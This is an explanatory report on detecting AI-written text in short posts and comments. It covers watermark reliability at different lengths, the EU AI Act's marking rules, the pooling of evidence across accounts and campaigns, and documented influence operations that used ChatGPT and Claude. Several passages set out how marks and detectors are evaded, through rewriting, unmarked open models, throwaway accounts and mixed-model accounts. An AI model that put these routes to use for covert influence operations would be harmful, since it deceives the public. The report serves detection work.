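An operator's generation settings also affect the entropy of the text. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, write book reports using its recommended settings, which exclude unlikely words. Although book reports seemingly allow a lot of freedom, these settings left an average of only about 1.4 candidate tokens at each step. SynthID-Text detected 14% of the reports at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

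An operator can compensate by pushing the model harder towards green tokens, but this lowers the quality of the text somewhat. Lin and colleagues measured this loss with watermarks adjusted to a detection rate of about 95%. On one test with short answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.5 with a "hard" watermark, which allows only green tokens. It scored 37.8 with their own method, which generates one unmarked and four marked continuations, then selects one that balances closeness to the unmarked version against the number of green tokens.

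With a "soft" watermark, which favors green tokens without banning red ones, the model scored 41.0 with or without the new method. The damage therefore came from how the hard watermark forced the model's choices, and watermarking doesn't always make short answers worse. However, the overall detection rates combine ten tasks, so they don't show how often the tests detected the watermark in short answers.

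### How much room each genre leaves

The table ranks kinds of text by how much choice they usually leave a model. The order follows from watermarks' need for entropy, not from an experiment that compared them all.

| Kind of text | What the model can choose | Room for a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, opinions and personal accounts | Content, order and wording | Most |
| Summaries and news based on supplied facts | Emphasis, order and wording | Considerable |
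| Translation | Synonyms and sentence structure, with the meaning fixed | Some |
| Short factual answers | The words around the fact | Little |
| Code | Names, comments and some of the structure | Little, and very little for a short command |
| Exact quotation | Nothing | None |

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a sentence that names Newton's most famous work. Android Authority reports that after "Principia" the sentence can only continue with "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words to carry a watermark. Anthropic also says that code leaves less room for a watermark because it often has to be exact. According to the Free Press Journal, the company warns that a test may find no watermark in very short or narrowly factual passages.

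The upper half is less certain, because entropy depends on the model as well as the genre. Chen and colleagues describe creative writing and book reports as harder cases than continuing ordinary web pages. A chatbot may give nearly all the probability to a single next word throughout a story, even if human writers would continue it in very different ways. Some researchers have found that instruction-tuned models use a narrower range of language, which could make their text easier for ordinary detectors to identify but harder to watermark.

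Replies can leave less room for a watermark than their genre suggests, because the earlier message may already determine much of the wording. The green-list test doesn't require that message, and supplying it couldn't increase the choice of words the model had when it wrote the reply.

A model that proofreads a text copies most of it, as in quotation, and can watermark only its corrections. Suppose it returns an essay of 650 tokens with 20 changes, all of them green, and half of the other tokens are green by chance. The green count is then 335 instead of the expected 325, and z is only 0.8. Light corrections should therefore rarely trigger a strict test, although a heavy edit could.

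### Detection at 127, 200 and 400 tokens

Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to continue passages from web pages, with settings that allowed a fairly wide choice of words. They compared SynthID-Text with a version of it that marks tokens in pairs using their own method, TTMark.

The table shows how much unedited text each version caught.

| Watermark | Tokens | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 0.01% | Caught at 0.001% |
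|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 200 | 71.8% | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| SynthID-Text with TTMark | 200 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 400 | 92.9% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| SynthID-Text with TTMark | 400 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

These false-positive rates are far lower than the 5% at which Janga and Zhan's best ordinary detector caught 59% of 200-token machine texts. The comparison is rough because the models and texts were different.

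Pairing tokens helps because it reduces the noise. When entropy is low, the expected signal from a choice is roughly proportional to its entropy. A pair has about twice the entropy of a single token, so half as many choices give the same total signal, and the random variation in that total is smaller by a factor of √2. In theory, this raises z by about 41%, as much as doubling the length of the text would.

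The results fit this theory well. For 200-token passages marked with SynthID-Text, the median p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high) corresponds to a z-score of about 4.3. The z-score was about 6.1 with TTMark, and 5.9 with twice as much text but no pairing.

If z keeps shrinking with the square root of length, the median 50-token passage would have a z of about 2.1 with SynthID-Text, just below the threshold for 1% false positives, and about 3.0 with TTMark, just below the threshold for 0.1%. At 30 tokens, the figures would be about 1.7 and 2.4. These are extrapolations, and comments may leave less choice of words than web pages do.

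#### Does codebook search suit comments?

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, tested their watermark on texts of 127 tokens. The watermark shows that a model wrote the text and also carries a 24-bit identifier, enough to distinguish about 16.8 million users or sessions.

A secret codebook assigns each identifier a string of 127 bits. At each token, the key splits the vocabulary into two halves, and the next bit of the string decides which half receives a bonus. The tester reads one bit from each token and searches the codebook for the closest string. Any two strings differ in at least 35 places, so the tester can find the right one with up to 17 bits wrong.

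With at most 1% false positives, the method recovered the full identifier from between 97.5% and 100% of texts by base models. It did worse on two instruction-tuned models, whose next words are more predictable. Comparing the bits position by position recovered 90% and 96% of their identifiers. The comparison that Janas and colleagues recommend, which is more robust to inserted or deleted words, recovered 62% and 76%. In 200-token texts, the recommended comparison recovered 91% and 97%.

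Janas and colleagues conclude that the method is well suited to short comments, product reviews and social media posts. They tested it on text of roughly 85 to 105 English words. The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test were nearly that long, averaging 80 words, but many comments are far shorter. The Reddit and Telegram messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues generated averaged 130 to 143 characters, or very roughly 30 to 40 tokens.

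A 30-token comment can't carry the same identifier reliably. There are about 1.07 billion possible 30-bit strings, and 16.8 million of them would be valid identifiers, so about 1.6% of human comments would match one by chance even if the tester required a perfect match. That requirement would also miss most marked comments. In the experiments, about 6% of bits from base models were wrong, so only about 16% of their comments would have no errors. For instruction-tuned models, about 15% of bits were wrong, which would leave fewer than 1% of comments without errors.

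Detecting the watermark without identifying the user is much easier. Suppose the tester looks for one known 30-bit pattern and flags any comment that matches at least 22 bits. About 0.8% of human comments would match that many by chance. With 15% of bits wrong, the test would catch 97% of marked comments. Requiring 26 matches would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.003%, but the test would then catch about half of marked comments.

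This calculation assumes that comments allow as much choice of wording as the essays and answers in the experiment, and that nobody edits them. It also assumes the same very large bonus, which multiplies the weight of favoured tokens by about 400. Janas and colleagues found that the watermark only modestly affected perceived quality but made the text less predictable to a language model. Their evidence supports the method for a fairly long review, but a version without identifiers still needs to be tested on one-sentence comments.

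### The EU's 200-token line

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 is legally binding. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission.

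The Code requires most kinds of content to be marked with both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. A comment or chat message is free-form text, which can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only marking.

The Code requires an imperceptible watermark "with the exception of very short text". Providers must still watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Code's glossary defines very short text as anything below 200 tokens, and that the drafters expect this limit to fall as methods improve. Two hundred tokens is roughly 130 to 170 English words, so most comments and many reviews are exempt.

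The exemption lets companies leave short text unmarked but doesn't forbid them to mark it. It applies to the text a system generates, which may differ from the text someone posts. For example, a user could ask for ten comments in one 400-token response. The response would need a watermark, but each comment, posted separately, would contain only about 40 marked tokens.

The 200-token threshold also allows for unreliable detection. Under Chen and colleagues' favourable settings, SynthID-Text missed 28% of passages of that length at a 0.1% false positive rate. The Code tells signatories to measure how error rates vary with length and kind of text, but its reliability provision sets no maximum error rate.

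The marking rules took effect in stages:

- **10 June 2026:** The final Code appeared, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a guide by a law firm.
- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 began to apply, including the marking duty for systems new to the market.
- **2 December 2026:** The marking duty began to apply to systems that were already on the market before 2 August.
- **2 February 2027:** Signatories must have made their watermark tests work with those of other providers.

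Companies don't have to mark text generated before 2 August. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mark

Anthropic has signed the Code and, in its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, commits to embedding watermarks in all text generated by Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. The commitment applies worldwide and covers the chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code and the interface developers use to build their own products. According to the page, marking for older models is in progress.

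A watermark shows that Claude may have processed a text, but doesn't prove that Claude wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude had translated or tidied it. The proofreading example suggests that a translated text is much more likely to test positive than one with a few corrections, because Claude chooses nearly every word of a translation.

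Google developed SynthID-Text and introduced it in its Gemini app in 2024. It is unclear how much of the text from Gemini models in other companies' products carries the mark, or whether OpenAI now marks text from ChatGPT. Android Authority, in its article about Claude's watermark, hoped that Gemini and ChatGPT would "embrace text watermarking", which suggests that the practice was not well established or well known. The legal duty now covers older systems too, but that doesn't prove that any particular product complies.

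Outsiders can't yet calculate how well Claude's watermark works on a comment of a given length. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* says that Anthropic has not published exact figures for how much of the watermark remains after editing, and that one sentence is usually too short for a reliable result.

### The coverage gap

A watermark test can only detect text from a model that adds the watermark. If 30% of machine-written comments on a platform come from such models, and the test detects 20% of those, it detects 6% of all machine-written comments. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the comment. If the comment had a 50% chance of being machine-written before the test, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 48%. A positive result at a strict threshold is strong evidence that the comment was machine-written.

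Open-weight models account for part of this gap. Green lists and tournaments are usually part of the program that selects tokens, which is separate from the model's weights. People who run a downloaded model control that program and can leave the watermark out. The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models but doesn't require it. A company that offers a service based on an open model must still mark the output, but a covert operator has a strong incentive to choose an unmarked model.

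Rewriting also weakens a watermark, because new words replace the ones the key influenced. Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase 30% of each 200-token passage. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-Text then detected 59% of the passages, and the TTMark version detected 72%. Translating the same share into another language and back gave almost the same results. Replacing all of the text would weaken the watermark more, and Google says translation can greatly reduce confidence in a SynthID-Text result, according to Every. Janas and colleagues left heavy rewriting out of their tests, arguing that someone able to do it could often generate a new, unmarked text instead.

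Mixing in human-written text weakens the watermark signal. If 100 marked tokens, 70 of them green, appear in a document with 900 human-written tokens, z is about 1.3 for the whole document, compared with 4 for the marked passage alone. A tester can search for the marked passage instead. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the TTMark version missed 5% of marked passages with a false-positive rate of 1%, and ordinary SynthID-Text missed 23% with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. A document made of many unrelated short comments has no long marked passage to find.

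The Code also mentions logging for text, in which a provider records its system's output and compares suspect texts with the record. Logging doesn't depend on the model having had a choice of words, so it could identify a distinctive one-sentence comment. It can't show whether a person or the model wrote "Congratulations!", because people write that too. Storing users' output also raises privacy problems. Under the Code, logging is an optional addition to marking and can't replace it.

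The Code generally requires providers to offer free detection, but lets them restrict watermark tests for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because unreliable results could mislead the public. Its examples of such experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, but not social media platforms, which have the most comments to check. The Code does encourage providers to help build detection into platforms.

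Each watermark also needs its own test. A moderator who runs ten providers' tests, each with 1% false positives, could wrongly flag nearly 10% of human comments. Stricter thresholds would avoid this but miss more short watermarked comments. The shared access that the Code requires by February 2027 will make it easier to find the right test, but it won't increase the evidence available in a 30-token reply.

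## Detecting accounts and campaigns from many messages

A 30-token reply rarely contains enough evidence for a verdict, but the account that posted it may have posted hundreds more. Aggregation combines weak evidence from many messages into one judgment about an account or campaign. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues used this idea in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) to answer Sadasivan and colleagues' pessimism about detection. They proved that if human and machine messages differ at all, enough independent messages from one source will show whether it is human or machine.

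### How weak evidence adds up

Let d be the total variation distance between single human messages and single machine messages. The proof has three steps:

1. Some set of messages exists that a machine writes more often than people do, with a difference in probability of exactly d. If people write a message from this set with probability p, the machine does so with probability p + d.
2. The detector collects n messages from one source and counts how many belong to the set. On average the count is pn for a person and (p + d)n for a machine.
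3. The detector calls the source a machine if the count exceeds the midpoint, (p + d/2)n. For either kind of source, the chance of error is at most e^(−nd²/2).

The chance of error shrinks exponentially as messages accumulate, and the number of messages that guarantees a given reliability is on the order of 1/d². To reach an AUC of A, Chakraborty and colleagues derive

n ≥ (1/d²) × ln(2 / (1 − A)).

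If d is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595 on one message, but the formula gives an AUC of 0.95 after about 370 messages. If d is 0.05, reaching 0.95 takes about 1,480 messages. The derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper bound on AUC that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, which isn't true in general. Without that assumption, the same steps guarantee an AUC of 0.95 after about 600 messages when d is 0.1, and the number of messages needed is still proportional to 1/d².

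Some differences take far fewer messages to find. Suppose 1% of a bot's messages contain a slip no person would make, such as a chatbot's refusal posted by mistake, and the rest are just like human messages. Then d is 0.01 and 1/d² is 10,000, yet 300 messages have a 95% chance of including at least one slip. Averaging scores would hide these slips, so it makes sense to search for them separately.

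The theorem implies that pooling tweets can make adapted models easier to detect. Dawkins and colleagues' best classifier correctly classified 71.6% of single tweets by an adapted GPT-4o. If it misclassified human and AI tweets at the same rate, a majority vote over 21 independent tweets from one account would be right about 98% of the time. But pooling can't help a detector such as GPTZero, which did no better than guessing on each tweet.

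Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments provide only limited support for pooling separate messages, because most of them lengthened a single text instead. In one exception, the AUC of a simple classifier based on word counts rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. Under the bell-curve model, a second independent passage should raise an AUC of 0.73 only to about 0.81. Much of the gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps retraining the classifier on pairs.

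### The cost of correlated messages

The theorem assumes that there are many messages, that they all come from one source, that they are independent, and that the difference between human and machine writing persists from message to message. Independence is the least realistic assumption. One person's messages share vocabulary, topics and punctuation habits, so a detector that scores one of them too high will probably score the next one too high as well.

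Suppose a detector's average score is half a standard deviation higher for machine messages than for human ones. The table shows the effect of averaging its scores across an account's messages, first if the scores are independent and then if any two scores for the same author have a correlation of 0.1. The last two columns give the share of machine accounts caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of human accounts.

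| Messages | AUC, independent | AUC, correlation 0.1 | Caught, independent | Caught, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 46% | 16% |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.86 | above 99% | 21% |

If the correlation between messages is r, n messages provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 messages are equivalent to about seven independent ones, 100 are equivalent to about nine, and no number is equivalent to more than ten. The AUC therefore never exceeds 0.87, however long the account's history.

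Ignoring the correlation also produces false alarms. An operator who assumed independence and set the threshold for 1% false positives would wrongly flag 8.6% of human accounts with 20 messages and 24% of those with 100. Setting the threshold on whole human accounts with about as many messages as the account being tested corrects this.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to messages that depend on earlier ones, but the proof works only if the dependence is weak compared with d. If all of an author's messages depend on one another, the strength of the dependence must be below about d/2, which is 0.05 when d is 0.1. Detection may still be possible when the dependence is stronger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

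### Tests on bot accounts

Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each user's messages to score each account. They tested this on their own imitations of Reddit and Telegram users and on Fox8-23, the collection of tweets by real bot accounts. The table compares the AUC on single messages with the AUC on accounts.

| Detector | Imitations, single messages | Imitations, accounts | Fox8-23, single messages | Fox8-23, accounts |
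|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det | 0.603 | 0.626 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Linguistic features, trained on imitations | 0.858 | 0.960 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| RoBERTa, trained on imitations | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

Every detector did better on accounts than on single messages. On Fox8-23, a classifier based on a multilingual version of BERT did best. Its AUC rose from 0.72 on one message to about 0.97 on 20 messages and 0.989 on all of an account's messages.

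Under the bell-curve model, 20 independent messages would have raised that classifier's AUC to above 0.99. Its AUC of 0.97 matches what about ten independent messages would give, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.05 between messages. This correlation was weak enough for aggregation to help a great deal. If 2% of accounts were bots and the threshold gave 1% false positives, about 12% of flagged accounts would be bots with one message per account, and about 56% with 20.

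Pooling can also help very little. OSM-Det's AUC on single messages was about the same in both collections, but pooling raised it by 0.24 on Fox8-23 and by only 0.02 on the imitations. A likely reason is that OSM-Det was trained on English posts, while the imitations covered 17 languages. If a language such as Greek or Korean shifts OSM-Det's scores, it shifts them for every message by a user who writes in that language, whether human or imitated, and averaging does not remove the shift.

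Fox8-23 is probably an easy test, because its bots revealed themselves and its tweets predate the current level of AI writing. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore warn that detectors that do well on it may struggle against the more advanced bots on today's platforms. Their results are strong evidence that pooling messages helps, but they only weakly support the idea that a detector could reach an AUC of 0.97 against a careful operator.

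### Grouping messages by user, time and topic

A campaign can spread its messages across so many accounts that no single account provides much evidence. In *Towards Real-Time and Unsupervised Campaign Detection in Social Media* (2020), Assenmacher, Adam and colleagues argue that detecting campaigns is far more meaningful than analysing single accounts, but also harder. Their method groups similar messages as they arrive and looks for signs of coordination.

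Grouping similar messages works well for detecting campaigns that copy and paste. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes a search for such campaigns that linked tweets with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A campaign can avoid these links by using a language model to make the same point in hundreds of different ways. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues built artificial campaigns with a language model and found that the campaigns could escape detectors that group similar messages.

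The alternative is to group messages by how machine-like they seem. *Lost in Transformation* reports that unreliable classifiers can still reveal a campaign if the campaign spreads a large amount of artificial content at once.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) had a GPT model write messages, mixed them into streams of real posts and compared several detectors. A detector based on RoBERTa did best. Grimme then grouped its results by user, by period and by topic, which revealed clear patterns of the small campaigns planted in these artificial scenarios.

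Grouping messages can work even with a mediocre detector. Suppose 500 posts on one topic appear within an hour, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. If people wrote all 500, it would flag about 25, with a standard deviation of about five. If a machine wrote 100 of them and the detector catches 40% of machine posts, it would flag about 60. No single flag is reliable, but the total is about seven standard deviations above the number expected if people wrote every post.

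However, a 12% false-positive rate on that topic would also produce about 60 flags if people had written every post. Such an increase in the false-positive rate is plausible, because the rate varies by genre and a breaking story can prompt thousands of people to post similar headlines. The threshold therefore has to account for each topic's normal rate of flags, which is unknown for a new topic. It must also account for the number of groups searched, because among 10,000 combinations of topic and hour, chance alone would push more than a dozen above three standard deviations.

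Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. Unlike the planted campaigns, these posts had no record of who wrote them, so this part of the study can't measure the method's accuracy. The increase could reflect covert campaigns, supporters who used a chatbot to polish their posts, or a change in topics that raised the false-positive rate. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need confirmed campaigns from the same period, or human posts on the same topics from before language models could write convincingly.

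Researchers can also look for coordinated accounts first, then check those accounts for machine-written text. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), researchers ran an AI-text detector on accounts they had already identified as coordinated. They chose a cautious detector to avoid flagging legitimate users, and 87% to 97% of its flags on a validation set were correct. If half of that set was machine-written, only about 12% to 40% of the detector's flags would be correct on a platform where 2% of posts are machine-written. Narrowing the search to suspicious accounts therefore makes each flag more reliable, provided that machine text is more common among them.

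### Throwaway accounts and missing data

An operator can defeat account-level aggregation by using each account only once, but not all operators do. The network in *Digital Yard Signs* had at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, or about 190 posts per account, far more than the 20 messages in the Fox8-23 test.

Grouping messages by time and topic partly solves the problem of throwaway accounts, because 200 accounts with one message each still supply 200 messages. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* gives a reason to expect such groups in astroturfing, where a hidden campaign poses as a grassroots movement. It argues that the people hired for these campaigns have little motivation to invent distinct personas or vary their behaviour, and that coordination is hard to hide because every information campaign needs it.

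Language models weaken the part of that argument that depends on writing style, because they can produce 200 different voices, while a person attempting this might get bored or cut corners. The campaign still has to promote a shared message, usually while the topic is in the news, so similarities in timing and purpose are harder to remove. An operator could spread the posts over months and many topics, but that would make the campaign less useful for influencing a particular event.

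Investigators may also lack the messages. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) reports that researchers have lost access to the platform data they would need to detect such operations. Even with data, they have to know where to look. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), most researchers find bot networks by chance or through outside tips. Platforms have all the messages and can search them systematically, so analyzing many messages together helps them more than it helps outsiders.

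### Accounts that mix human and machine text

If a person writes some of an account's messages, the account's average score moves towards the human average. When half of the messages are machine-written, the gap between the two averages is half as large, and the detector needs four times as many messages to reach the same AUC. In the example with independent messages, 20 messages would then give an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.94, and it would take 80 to reach 0.94. If only one message in ten were machine-written, it would take 2,000.

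The order of the messages can help detection. A hijacked or purchased account may have 200 messages by its original owner, followed by 20 from a machine. Averaging the detector's scores over all 220 shrinks the difference from human writing to one eleventh of its size in the last 20. Averaging each period separately can avoid this, although every extra period checked adds another chance of a false alarm.

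For mixed accounts, it also matters whether aggregation is meant to find AI-written text or bots. Someone who drafts every LinkedIn post with a chatbot will have a high average score without being a bot. Single texts can be mixed too, and studies have to decide how to count them. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) counts texts that Pangram labels "Mixed" as detected AI, but uses the results to estimate how common AI content is, not to judge individual documents.

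### Several models behind one account

Switching between models does little to hinder detection of an account if the detector gives all the models higher scores than it gives people. The account's average score then lies between the averages for those models. In the study by Trokhymovych and colleagues, for example, Binoculars separated Gemma's messages from human ones better than it separated Qwen's, and an account that used both models would fall in between. Training a detector on several models helps to keep all their scores above human scores. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of posts on X, trained its detector on tweets by four models from different companies.

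Switching between models is a bigger problem when a detector scores one model's text as more human than human writing. Tang and colleagues' simple predictability detector scored text from GPT-OSS-20B this way, but not text from GPT-OSS-120B. Under the bell-curve model, an account that split its messages evenly between the two would look more human than a typical person, and more messages would make this mistake more consistent.

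This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes an ideal detector built with knowledge of how both people and the machine write. That detector would treat an unusually human-looking score as evidence of GPT-OSS-20B. A real detector could also flag accounts whose averages are far from normal in either direction, but it would then wrongly flag people with unusual styles at both ends of the scale.

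### Writers whom the detector misjudges every time

The most serious objection is that the messages in one account come from one person, whose writing may be much closer to a model's than the average person's is. Chakraborty and colleagues instead compare the model's writing with a single distribution of human writing, and argue that the diversity of the human population makes it hard for a model to match that distribution exactly.

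In the earlier example, the correlation of 0.1 means that lasting differences between authors account for 10% of the variation in scores. About 6% of people would then have a long-run average above that of the typical machine account. More messages reduce the random variation around each person's average but don't change the average itself, so the detector classifies these people as machines with increasing confidence.

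A majority vote has the same problem. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of the messages written by most people, but 62% of those written by a smaller group, who make up one in 20 writers. Its overall false-positive rate is 5%. When it judges accounts by a majority of 21 messages, it almost never flags anyone in the larger group, but it flags 87% of the people in the smaller one. With 101 messages, that rises to about 99%. Aggregation barely lowers the overall rate of false accusations, and nearly all of them now fall on the smaller group. Second-language writers could be in that group, since some detectors flag their work far more often.

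When a few accounts post most of the flagged texts, they are not necessarily using AI. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* reports that about 1.4% of texts in a collection of election posts seemed to be AI-generated, and that roughly 3% of the accounts spreading such texts were responsible for 80% of them. Bots would produce this pattern, but so would a small number of people whose ordinary style the detector mistakes for AI writing.

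Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their models to ban accounts automatically and want a human to review any punishment. A reviewer can check posting times, links between accounts and the account's earlier writing, where errors have different causes from errors in the text scores. The researchers suggest combining text scores with such behavioural and network data, but haven't yet tested this.

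Earlier posts are especially useful for a person whose writing the detector always misjudges. If an account's posts from before 2022 score as high as its recent ones, the scores probably reflect the person's style. A sudden rise in scores would be more suspicious, but it could also mean the person had started using a chatbot to translate or correct their posts. New accounts have no earlier posts to compare.

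## Where influence operations are most and least exposed

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its text can expose it, but investigators can also examine the accounts that post the text, the websites that carry it and the people who supposedly wrote it. If a commercial model produced the text, the company that runs the model can also read the prompts. An operation may therefore be exposed even if it uses a format in which AI-written text is hard to detect.

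### Five formats compared

The table compares five formats. M marks an experimental measurement, C an observation from a documented operation, and I an inference.

| Format | Typical length | Evidence in one item | Chance of a usable watermark | What aggregation adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on fake news sites | Three or four paragraphs in one operation (C), often several hundred words (I) | High: three commercial detectors missed at most 1.7% of news articles in a model's default style (M) | Good if the model adds one: 93% caught at 400 tokens (M) | Near-copies, shared hosting and timing can link sites (C) |
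| Long posts | 150 to 500 words (I) | High: the same detectors missed at most 4.5% of blog passages (M) | Fair if the model adds one: 72% caught at 200 tokens (M) | Several posts by one account can confirm a suspicion (I) |
| Short posts | 15 to 50 words (I) | Low: off-the-shelf detectors did no better than guessing on tweets by an adapted GPT-4o (M) | Poor (I) | A lot: one classifier's AUC rose from 0.72 on one tweet to 0.97 on 20 (M) |
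| Replies and comments | Up to ten words in one operation (C), 130 to 143 characters on average in one experiment (M) | Low: Binoculars had an AUC of 0.62 on messages of up to 50 characters (M) | Very poor (I) | Varies: Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.67 on messages to 0.75 on accounts (M) |
| Private chats | One or two sentences per message (I) | Low (I) | Very poor for one message, better for a long conversation (I) | Potentially a lot, but few people can read the messages (I) |

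The measurements come from experiments by Jabarian and Imas, Chen and colleagues, Dawkins and colleagues, and Trokhymovych and colleagues. The figures for articles and long posts are for text generated without any special effort to make it sound human, so a careful operator would be harder to catch.

A ten-word comment has about 12 to 15 tokens. If 70% of its tokens are green, as in the green-list example, its expected z is about 1.5, far below the strict threshold of 4. Pooling comments could raise z above that threshold. One operation generated 220 comments for a single video. At 12 usable tokens each, they would total 2,640 tokens, giving an expected z of about 21, or about 5 if only 55% of the tokens were green. For pooling to work, the tester would first have to identify which comments belonged together, and the comments couldn't repeat the same few phrases.

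### Fake news sites and planted articles

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that posed as local newsrooms on six continents. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite political stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, so a detector would have had plenty of text to analyze.

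The strongest clues Anthropic reports came from outside the text. The agency had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic placed the network in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads, from 1 (lowest) to 6.

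Influence operations have spread further by placing articles in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote long commentaries that appeared on African news sites. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and his photo matched the profile picture of a law student in St Petersburg.

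One small clue in the text was a garbled sentence, left when someone removed the long dashes from an article, apparently to make it look less machine-written. But the investigation had started with a lead from Meta, which had found related Facebook pages. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 4 because news sites had published its articles.

An Iranian operation used the same approach on a larger scale, as OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of these journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed freelancer whose column about the war with Iran ran in a small Florida newspaper. The operators used ChatGPT to revise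 English-language articles, so a detector might have labelled some of them as mixed or human. An editor who checked whether Hoskins existed would have been more likely to notice the deception.

A fake institution may publish hardly any machine-written text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Even a perfect detector of machine writing would therefore have flagged few of them.

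OpenAI found the website by investigating AI-generated social media posts that promoted it. Journalists could then check the institute's claims without detection software. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, PNAS Nexus) examines DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study covered nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site's output doubled while its articles remained as persuasive as before. A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as a bigger budget. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University had exposed the site in December 2023, and the Clemson team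 had found instructions to the model left in some of its articles.

### Generated posts, comments and replies

Many documented operations have used much shorter texts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that asked ChatGPT for large numbers of political comments, typically up to ten words long. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos on five channels the company had created. On Facebook, other accounts posted comments under news reports by real outlets.

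A single such comment contains almost no evidence of who wrote it, but the accounts looked odd. The TikTok accounts had posted no videos and followed nobody, and the Facebook accounts typically had no friends.

A second operation in the same report, probably from China, generated the 220 comments used in the watermark example. They were reactions to a video that falsely accused a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of the visible discussion was probably machine-written. Some accounts had names that didn't match the language of their comments, such as a Korean name on a comment in Urdu.

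In a third case, an operation linked to Iran used ChatGPT to write tweets in batches of about a dozen, for accounts posing as residents of Scotland, Ireland and other places. One account that usually wrote in English about Scotland once posted in Spanish about Gaza. OpenAI suggests this was an operator's mistake.

Replies can also expose an operation when they are off-topic. An operation described in February 2026 defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The local edition of *Rolling Stone* had written about him, and the operation attacked the magazine in comments on its posts about music. One puzzled user answered "eh????". A language model can write a reply that fits its thread, but these operators wanted to discuss something else.

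Platforms and journalists have found some of these networks independently. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that X had suspended without OpenAI's help. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), which has the same title as the June report, describes a China-linked network on X that kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar had discovered part of that network.

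#### The University of Zurich experiment

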